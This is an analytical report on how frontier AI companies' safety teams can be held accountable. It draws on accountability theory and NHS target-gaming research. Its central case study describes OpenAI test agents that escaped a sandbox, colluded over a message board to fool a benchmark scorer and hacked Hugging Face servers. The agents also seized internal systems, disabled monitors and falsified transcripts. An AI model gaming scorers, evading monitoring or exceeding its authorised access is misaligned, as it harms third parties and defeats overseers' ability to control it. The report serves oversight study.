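# How the Safety Teams of Frontier AI Companies Can Be Held Accountable

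## What an AI company's safety function does and to whom it answers

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each employs staff who study what harm a new model could do and how to prevent it. Because these staff work under many job titles and in several departments, this report uses "safety function" to mean the people and committees inside a company who assess a model's dangers, set safeguards, and advise on or approve its training, use and release.

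The journalist Sweta Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, although technology companies have themselves called for independent assessments and more government oversight. A mistake by the safety function may therefore reach the public before anyone else can catch it.

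### From training to release

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the dangers it tests for, the safeguards it requires and who decides. It also sets the order of work. While a model is still in training, staff begin testing it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. In automated tests, software sends the model a long list of prompts, and a second model often grades the answers. In red-teaming, people try to get past the model's safeguards by using role-play, giving misleading instructions or rephrasing the same question many times. Google DeepMind uses both methods. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI adds deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers.

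Staff then choose safeguards based on the test results. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit who can access it, or monitor it in use. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

Safety staff describe the dangers and the state of the safeguards in a risk report, and advise for or against release. Managers usually make the final decision, sometimes after several layers of review, as at OpenAI. They can overrule good advice or follow bad advice, and an outsider who sees only the release cannot tell which happened.

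Test scores can also mislead. In a paper of 13 November 2026, which Kumari describes, Anthropic criticised tests that send a model one prompt and count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on such a test, though a person in distress may need an empathetic answer and directions to human help. A user can also mislead a model over the course of a conversation. In Anthropic's example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. The company's remedy is to simulate whole conversations and fail the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Safety staff usually choose the tests as well as report the scores, so anyone checking their work has to examine the tests.

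### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountable" is often little more than praise.

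An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. A company that publishes a risk report and takes no questions is transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the contents. A chief executive who tells the safety staff which dangers to test for controls them, but the staff are accountable only when they have to explain what they did. Judith Gruber (1986) points out in *Controlling Bureaucracies* that officials are not under citizens' control just because they happen to do what citizens want, and the same is true of a safety team whose verdicts happen to be right.

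For Bovens, the consequences range from fines to the discomfort of explaining oneself on television, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to pressure the minister.

A safety function answers to five forums, at least in principle. Managers read its advice, set its budget and can dismiss its staff. The board of directors can question both the managers and the safety staff. Auditors compare the company's claims and practices with stated criteria. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties where a law gives them the power. The public, meaning journalists, researchers, legislators and customers, judges from what the company publishes or someone discloses. Bovens's list, made for public bodies, also includes professional peers, but AI safety researchers have no licence that a disciplinary tribunal could take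 away, as one could from a doctor who makes a serious error.

These forums want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A product manager may resent a delay that a regulator would applaud. The forums also face the problem of many hands. When one group writes a test, another sets the threshold, a committee reads the result and an executive signs, it is hard to tell who made a mistake. Outside forums often avoid the question by treating the company as a single body, or by calling its highest officer to account while the rank and file stay behind that person's "broad shoulders". Either way, the safety team answers only to its own superiors, who in an AI company are very often the people whose launch the team may want to stop.

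### Independent enough to say no, answerable for being wrong

In *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (2000), the political scientist Christopher Hood and the legal scholar Colin Scott give three marks of a body that oversees other parts of government: it tries to shape the conduct of others, it has an official mandate to do so, and it stands at arm's length from them, with no strict line of command between the two. A safety team tries to shape the conduct of the people who train and sell models, and the company's safety framework gives it a mandate of sorts. But it usually isn't at arm's length, because the executives whose plans it reviews have authority over it and can move its staff or cut its budget.

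Hood and Scott draw on the sociologist Donald Black, who held that overseers are more informal and sympathetic with people who are socially and professionally close to them. Safety staff share an employer, a field and often company stock with the people they check. The usual defence of this closeness is that insiders make the best overseers, and it has some force here because testing a frontier model takes skills and access that few outsiders have. Imperial China, by contrast, barred anyone with close relatives in the bureaucracy from the Censorate, which oversaw it.

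Distance alone, however, would let the team make mistakes without consequences. Hood and Scott list among their unanswered questions how overseers account for themselves and who assesses their performance. For a safety team, distance and accountability can conflict. Staff will learn to stop objecting if managers can punish every objection that later looks needless, but a careless team can carry on for years if nobody can punish anything. Much depends on who can impose consequences, and for what. A board that asks whether the staff reasoned well from what they knew at the time puts less pressure on the team's verdict than a manager who has just missed a launch date.

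### Four ways to fail

A safety team can approve a dangerous model. Any resulting harm may fall on people who have never used the product, and it may come months later, when investigators can no longer easily tell which test should have caught the danger.

A safety team can err by approving a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one. When it blocks a safe model, managers immediately see the company lose revenue and fall behind rivals, while customers never learn what they missed. Because the model stays unreleased, nobody gathers the evidence that would prove the team wrong. Staff who answer only to managers will therefore hear often about excessive caution and perhaps never about excessive leniency.

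Working on the wrong danger is harder to spot, because the work may be excellent. One known failing of regulators, according to Hood and Scott, is that they concentrate on what is doable or winnable, often at the expense of their real goals. In AI, the doable task is often improving results on an existing benchmark. A team could spend a year raising its model's refusal rate without addressing slow manipulation over a long conversation. Improving a measured figure without improving what it is meant to show is known as gaming, and people can do it in good faith.

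The last way a safety function can fail is by producing reassuring documents, such as a complete, well-organised and signed risk report based on tests that could not have found the danger. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing has a similar fault. In his account, auditors check an organisation's systems of control instead of looking directly at what it does, and the assurance they give is partly ritual. He also suggested that such auditing can lead responsible professionals to cheat their inspectors. Hood and Scott object that Power offered no systematic evidence for these claims, so the claims are better used as a guide to what to look for than as findings.

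### Five mechanisms and Hood's four forms of control

Companies, lawmakers and outside critics can hold a safety function accountable in five main ways. Procedural oversight checks that staff carried out prescribed steps, reviews and sign-offs. Outcome-based control rewards or penalises measured results and leaves the method to those who do the work. In managed competition, a principal (the party that commissions the work) has several teams or suppliers do comparable work under common rules and compares what they produce. In an audit, someone independent of the people being audited examines their claims, controls or practices against stated criteria. In public scrutiny, outsiders judge the work based on what a company publishes or someone discloses.

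The distinction between procedure and outcome follows Gruber's distinction between constraints on how officials decide and constraints on what they decide. A law can require an administrator to hold hearings, or to make decisions that increase the country's rice harvest. Gruber warns that the distinction is not absolute and that fixed procedures have drawbacks. If a police radar gun permanently records every reading, officers can no longer let off a prominent driver or one who offers a bribe, but they also cannot let off someone rushing a sick friend to hospital.

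Comparing these five mechanisms with an older scheme shows what they have in common and what they leave out. Hood (1995), in *Control Over Bureaucracy*, used the anthropologist Mary Douglas's theory of cultures to sort controls over public administration into four basic forms. Under oversight, which Hood then called review, someone in authority monitors and directs. Competition works through rivalry, as when a ministry publishes a league table of schools. Mutuality works through pressure from peers, as when two police officers patrol together. Contrived randomness makes it hard to predict who will work with whom or who will check what, so corrupt arrangements are difficult to set up. Multinational companies use it when they rotate their staff.

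Procedural oversight and audit both belong under oversight, though an audit fits less well when the company chooses and pays the auditor, because the auditor's authority then comes partly from the company being audited. Outcome-based control is oversight when a superior sets one team a target, and competition when someone ranks several teams by their results. Managed competition is competition, but someone has to write and enforce the common rules, which is oversight. Public scrutiny fits worst. Hood and Scott leave most outside critics out of their account of regulation because critics have no official mandate. Critics influence a company in a mixture of ways, since researchers exert something like peer pressure, journalists publish rankings, and the company cannot predict which document will leak.

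None of the five mechanisms relies mainly on mutuality or contrived randomness, but both could be added cheaply. Safety researchers from different companies could review one another's tests, and an auditor could choose at random which model or week of logs to inspect. Companies would find it harder to prepare reassuring documents if nobody knew in advance what would be inspected.

Hood did not expect any of the forms of control to work well alone, and thought the six possible pairings were likely to be unstable too. Each form has inherent limits, and relying on it more heavily produces more side effects, including the opposite of what was intended. If that holds for AI companies, a company that responds to every failure by adding another layer of the same control will probably make things worse at some point.

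### What anyone can observe

Whether an accountability mechanism can work depends on what can be observed. In the 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson classified public agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Public agencies have less freedom than private firms over their earnings, resources and goals, but the same test applies to firms.

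| Type of organisation | Activity observable? | Result observable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police on patrol |

"Observable" has to mean attributable as well as visible. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (2020) applied this distinction to more than 20,000 stated objectives of US federal agencies from 2000 to 2012. It counted an objective as observable if its attainment could be attributed directly to the agency's own activities, and as unobservable if it depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions outside the agency's control.

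The main result of a safety team's work is nearly impossible to observe, because it is the absence of a disaster. If nobody uses a company's model to make a weapon for a year, the safeguards may have worked, but it may also be that the model was too weak to help, that nobody tried, or that someone else's defences held.

A manager can count tests, hours of red-teaming and signatures, but it is much harder to tell whether the testers tried hard enough. A test that finds no dangerous ability produces the same record whether the ability was absent or the testers gave up early. Automated grading has not solved this problem. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that an AI grader may rate an answer safe because it includes a warning, even when it also contains harmful information. In August 2026 the company introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.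 The model it tested agreed with experienced human researchers in 60 per cent of cases.

Police chiefs have long faced a similar problem. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, noted that a city's murder rate can rise or fall for reasons largely unrelated to its police, and that the usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, measure process and may bear no relation to crime. Wilson advised working on a small scale by picking a specific problem in one neighbourhood, such as a bar with frequent brawls, intervening, and comparing conditions before and after. A safety team can similarly run one kind of attack on a model with and without a given safeguard. Anthropic's November paper makes a related distinction between observational tests, which record how a model behaves, and causal tests, which show whether a particular intervention changed the behaviour.

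The analogy fails for the most serious risks. Engineered pandemics, unlike brawls, don't happen often enough to count before and after a safeguard, so small measures help least with the catastrophic dangers that safety frameworks are largely about. Market competition doesn't show whether a safety team is succeeding either. Wilson observed that private schools and hospitals need not define success, because survival or failure in a competitive market defines it for them. An AI company's survival shows whether customers like its product, but a company can sell a dangerous model very well for quite some time.

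All this makes a safety team mostly a procedural organisation in Wilson's sense, with a fair amount of coping in the work that depends on judgement. Wilson expected managers of procedural organisations to concentrate on how staff do the job, because that is what they can see. Public agencies have drifted the same way, even when reformers wanted the opposite. Hood and Scott cite a five-country comparison of performance evaluation by Christopher Pollitt and colleagues, which found that close monitoring of processes and outputs was crowding out attention to results, despite talk of managing by performance.

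## Procedural oversight at OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI controls its safety work largely as Wilson would have predicted, by prescribing who must review a model, in what order and on what evidence. In July 2026 this procedure failed to prevent a serious accident. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by running code and using software tools. Some of them got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI needs to enforce its rules better if its staff broke them, but better enforcement would not help if staff followed rules that did not cover the danger.

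### The route to a release decision

The procedure dates from December 2023, when OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, the plan tied limits on development and deployment to a model's level of risk and created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group.

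The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in force at the time of the accident dates from April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with a Critical capability could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. Only a Critical model also needs them during development.

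A decision involves four groups. Testing teams measure what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards and recommends what else the model needs. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025).

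| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | Management | The model and its test results | Nothing under the framework |
| Safety Advisory Group | Management | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Nothing; it recommends |
| Management | The board, for the chief executive | The group's recommendations | Any training run or release |
| Safety and Security Committee | The board | Major releases and management's decisions | A release, until concerns are resolved |

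The board committee is the only reviewer in this chain that does not report to management. It is also the least directly involved in the tests, and depends on staff and managers to tell it what they found.

### Changes between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's senior safety posts changed hands quickly, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) describes. OpenAI moved the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring. The company then spread the team's work over several departments and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates in one-year terms. A spokesperson named Sandhini Agarwal as the group's chair, but the new framework did not list the other members. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness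 in its Safety Systems department, at up to $555,000 a year plus equity, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* (2025).

The board committee became more independent over the same period. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several employees who worked on the models and safeguards under review. By September 2024 Altman had left, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers the most important concession to be a rule that directors may consider only the company's mission when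 making safety and security decisions. A director who delays a launch for safety reasons therefore does not have to justify the lost revenue.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The company must also reassess the framework every year and show material changes to the board committee.

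OpenAI also changed the list of risks it tracked. The 2023 framework tracked four kinds of risk, including model autonomy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards to a list of "research categories", which it would study without setting formal thresholds. OpenAI restored "loss of control" as a named risk in May 2026, but described most of its thresholds for it as exploratory.

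### What staff knew, and when

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a technical report. They are the main public sources on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training, both against OpenAI's intentions | An internal team noticed both |
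| 27 June | Probed the research network during a test of hacking ability | Responders traced the activity to the test and to an improvised message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Put an internal service out of action | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and made repairs; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
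| 13 to 19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |
| 20 and 21 July | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and then the public |

On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover that its agents were involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

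The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators say that some tasks may be impossible. OpenAI had chosen to include the unsolved tasks anyway, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI had also chosen to let some agents work far longer than its products do, to measure the most they could achieve, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in the cheating.

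An outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day and reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. They read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

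They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

The investigation made no findings about human decisions and responsibilities, however, because its terms excluded them, along with OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier episodes in training. The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI limited its technical report mostly to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put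 the two reports at 37 and 91 pages. Neither report includes an examination by anyone outside OpenAI of who allowed the test to continue in June or to resume in July.

### Broken rules or missing rules

The release procedure barely applied because the model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody had to decide whether to release it, and the board committee had no release to delay. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer to customers, also took part, but it ran in the test without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

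The framework also did not require safeguards during development, because OpenAI had not classified the research model as Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, after the accident, was the company's first report that it could not rule out a Critical capability in cybersecurity. That finding concerned a different model, Astra.

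OpenAI's testing process has a circularity that better compliance would not have removed. The company runs tests such as ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model is, then chooses safeguards to match. To measure the model's full ability, staff switch some safeguards off, so the model is least guarded when the company knows least about it. This is tolerable if a model can do harm only after release, which was roughly true when OpenAI wrote the first framework.

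The May 2026 document came closer to covering the danger, because its definition of losing control includes a model evading its developer's controls, or taking actions on its own that would count as theft or extortion if a person took them. But OpenAI applied the assessment to models it had deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A reader cannot tell whether those cases included a research model taking a test.

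Monitoring had a similar gap. Before July, OpenAI used automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated these monitors on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its best models and large training runs. It did not run them on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

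OpenAI had an incident response plan, but the warnings did not reach the people who decided whether testing should resume. The plan included procedures for judging whether an event was a safety incident, how severe it was and whom to notify, and it listed employee reports among the ways an incident might come to light. An internal team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or understand its significance when they dealt with the compromised service in early July.

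It is unclear whether anyone broke a rule, because OpenAI has not published the plan. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report that they "could have". The June decision also looks worse now than it probably did then, because a test of hacking ability would be expected to set off alarms about hacking. The on-call staff may have followed a plan that left the decision to their judgement with little guidance.

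On the public evidence, OpenAI's release rules did not cover the danger, and its incident rules covered it too vaguely to require anyone to act. OpenAI could fix this by extending the release rules to training and testing, and by stating in the incident rules who must tell whom and what has to stop in the meantime.

### Stage reviews and safety cases

OpenAI did some of both. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It made monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when a worried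 employee would have needed a reason to stop the test.

The monitors use a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the work they watch. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

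By November the company had extended its reviews to three stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, in which staff train and test a model in isolation; internal deployment, in which employees use it for their work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. This closes much of the gap, since a research model now gets a formal check long before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open when either of these higher bodies has to take part.

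The other addition is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. Whereas a checklist only shows that staff ran the required tests, a safety case has to explain why those tests, together with the safeguards, are enough for this model in this setting. A reviewer of a safety case for ExploitGym might have asked what an agent would do with an impossible task and a very long time to work on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

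Two months later OpenAI had made some form of safety case compulsory. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report from November 2026, describes a central system that lets the company halt a model's work within 35 seconds. Every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The quality of these cases will depend on who approves them. If the team that wants to run an experiment writes the case and a colleague with the same deadline signs it, the result may be the reassuring paperwork that Power warned about.

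Some evidence suggests that the stricter procedure can halt training or a release. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. A monitor detected this, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October. The company promised to resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

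Holding back a nearly finished model is costly, so the decision is stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than a promise in a framework. But it came during a national argument about AI safety and a day before AI executives were due at the White House. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the advisory group, management or the board committee made the decision, so they do not know which part of the procedure worked.

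### Duties without owners

Researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI found in 2026 that AI companies' published frameworks leave some safety duties without a named owner. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how this can happen even in a document with a section on responsibility. That section makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. A regulator can fine these legal entities, but naming them does not establish which employee must respond to an alert.

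The same document specifies who may propose changes to it, from the head of Preparedness to the general counsel, and puts the legal department in charge of the process. It is less specific about incidents, which it leaves to "response teams" and "appropriate internal teams". A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it resembles what happened in May and June, when the staff who saw the warnings were not the leaders who needed them.

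After the accident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It had not settled these points earlier, even though it had an advisory group, a board committee and two frameworks. One likely reason is that it had built its procedure around releases. People seek a role in a release because it has a date, a product manager and a legal obligation to publish something, all of which a test running over a holiday weekend lacks.

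Naming an owner also has a drawback. An employee who will be blamed for missing a real alarm has a strong incentive to stop work at every false one, and colleagues will soon push to make the alarm less sensitive. The 30-minute rule helps because responders know in advance that they are expected to pause when in doubt.

### Whether rules are enough

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, argues that rules fail without a culture of care. The June alert gives this argument some support, because the test continued even though the alarm worked and the responders found the cause. No rulebook can list every odd event that ought to worry someone, so a company also needs people who will follow up on such events when no rule requires it. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the control of future AI systems, made a related complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety culture and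 processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its work since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. In November it also named outside assessors who will work inside the company, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

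The first part of the reply does not answer the criticism, since rival companies could have the same culture for the same commercial reasons. The list of measures answers it better. More conscientious staff would not have read 70,000 messages in five days, but a monitor that OpenAI already owned could have. Rules can also change habits, because people who have to defend a safety case every month may well get better at imagining what could go wrong. Still, everything on the list is a document or a technical control, and there is little public evidence on whether a junior engineer at OpenAI would now feel able to stop an expensive run.

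An overseer still has a practical reason to start with rules, because a board can't order its staff to care and would struggle to tell whether they did. It can order that monitors run on every test by a certain date, and then check whether they do.

### What a written procedure makes possible

Before anyone is hurt, reviewers can check whether procedures are being followed. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, nobody could have measured the harm that the agents were about to do, but anyone with access could have seen that the monitors were not running on the test. If a rule had required the monitors, a reviewer could have checked for them and held up the restart. Controls based on results could not have been triggered until Hugging Face was already under attack.

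Oversight procedures also leave records, and these show that staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Records of AI agents' work need protection from the agents themselves. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of them, apparently to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different sets of records, but an investigator needs to know that the agent could not have edited the transcript.

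Finally, a definite rule makes it easier to assign blame. If responders ignore a severe alert for an hour, the board can now ask who received the page and why the work continued, whereas for June it can ask only whether somebody used poor judgement. Written commitments also help outsiders. In his lawsuit, Bonta contrasts events with OpenAI's public assurances of strict controls and constant oversight, and asks the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, because one that promises exact steps is easier to sue than one whose documents say that reviews "may" take place "in some cases".

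## Control by results: hospital and ambulance targets in England

Control by results leaves less room for vague promises than a written procedure does, because someone in authority has to set a numerical target. England's National Health Service (NHS) tried a severe form of this in the early 2000s. The rest of the United Kingdom did not, so researchers could compare health services with and without it.

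### Star ratings and managers' jobs

In the early 1990s, some patients waited more than two years for non-emergency hospital treatment. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait of 18 months in England from March 2001, and said it would cut the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Emergency departments had a limit of four hours. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes.

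Every year the Department of Health published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that officials based the rating on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered most. A trust that failed badly on those got no stars.

Managers of three-star trusts gained more freedom from central control and could keep certain surpluses, while managers of zero-star trusts could lose their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that in the first year the health secretary called the 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their posts. The shame extended beyond managers. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because strangers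 were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet economic planning.

### Shorter waits and faster ambulances

Waits got shorter under the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but kept its limit at 12 months until 2003 and attached no penalties to it. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove trends common to both countries. On this measure, the share of patients on the English list who had waited more than six months fell by about 20 per cent, the share who had waited over nine months by about 35 per cent, and the share who had waited over a year by about 60 per cent. Waits still fell more in England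 than in Scotland when the researchers allowed for spending, staffing and death rates.

Scotland's published figures would have hidden much of this. They left out patients who had deferred treatment and some whose cases doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting more than a year, but under English counting rules Scotland would have missed its own target.

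In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), the same economists asked whether English hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other work. The average wait had fallen by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeded, had fallen by 55 days. Hospitals treated 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than they otherwise would have. The economists found no drop in emergency admissions, no sign that hospitals were sending patients home early, and no rise in death rates.

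Ambulance services also improved, but mostly where the ratings rewarded improvement. Bevan and Hamblin counted how many of England's roughly 30 ambulance trusts met each standard before the ratings began and in their last year. Category B calls are serious but not immediately life-threatening, and category C calls are not serious. The longer time limit was 14 minutes for urban trusts and 19 for rural ones.

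| Standard | Place in the star ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target until 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

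Wales had the same eight-minute target as England, but its government did not rank or shame anyone. When the Welsh service failed to reach 75 per cent, the government lowered the goal to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too.

This suggests that a target without consequences has little effect, but which consequences matter is less clear. Propper and colleagues could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the threat to managers' jobs. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) came closer by comparing England with Wales, because the main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. Bevan and Hamblin emphasise reputation most, citing a Wisconsin experiment in which Judith Hibbard and colleagues published quality ratings for some hospitals, sent ratings privately to others and gave a third group no ratings. The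 hospitals with published ratings made the greatest effort to improve, even though their managers correctly expected that a bad score would not lose them patients.

### Hitting the target and missing the point

Some of the reported improvement came from altered records. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which then assessed the quality of NHS care, plotted the number of ambulance calls by response time in minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. At some trusts it rose sharply just before eight minutes and fell sharply just after, which strongly implied that staff had rewritten times that were slightly too long. About a third of trusts had "corrected" their times. Bevan and Hamblin report that the largest corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, while total gains were as high as 20 per cent,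 so most of the improvement was probably real.

They worried more about inconsistent definitions. Each trust decided for itself which emergency calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Trusts also started timing their responses at different points.

To meet the four-hour target, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which also kept the ambulances from answering other calls. Others put trolleys in hallways and classed them as "beds". In 2004–05 official figures showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this.

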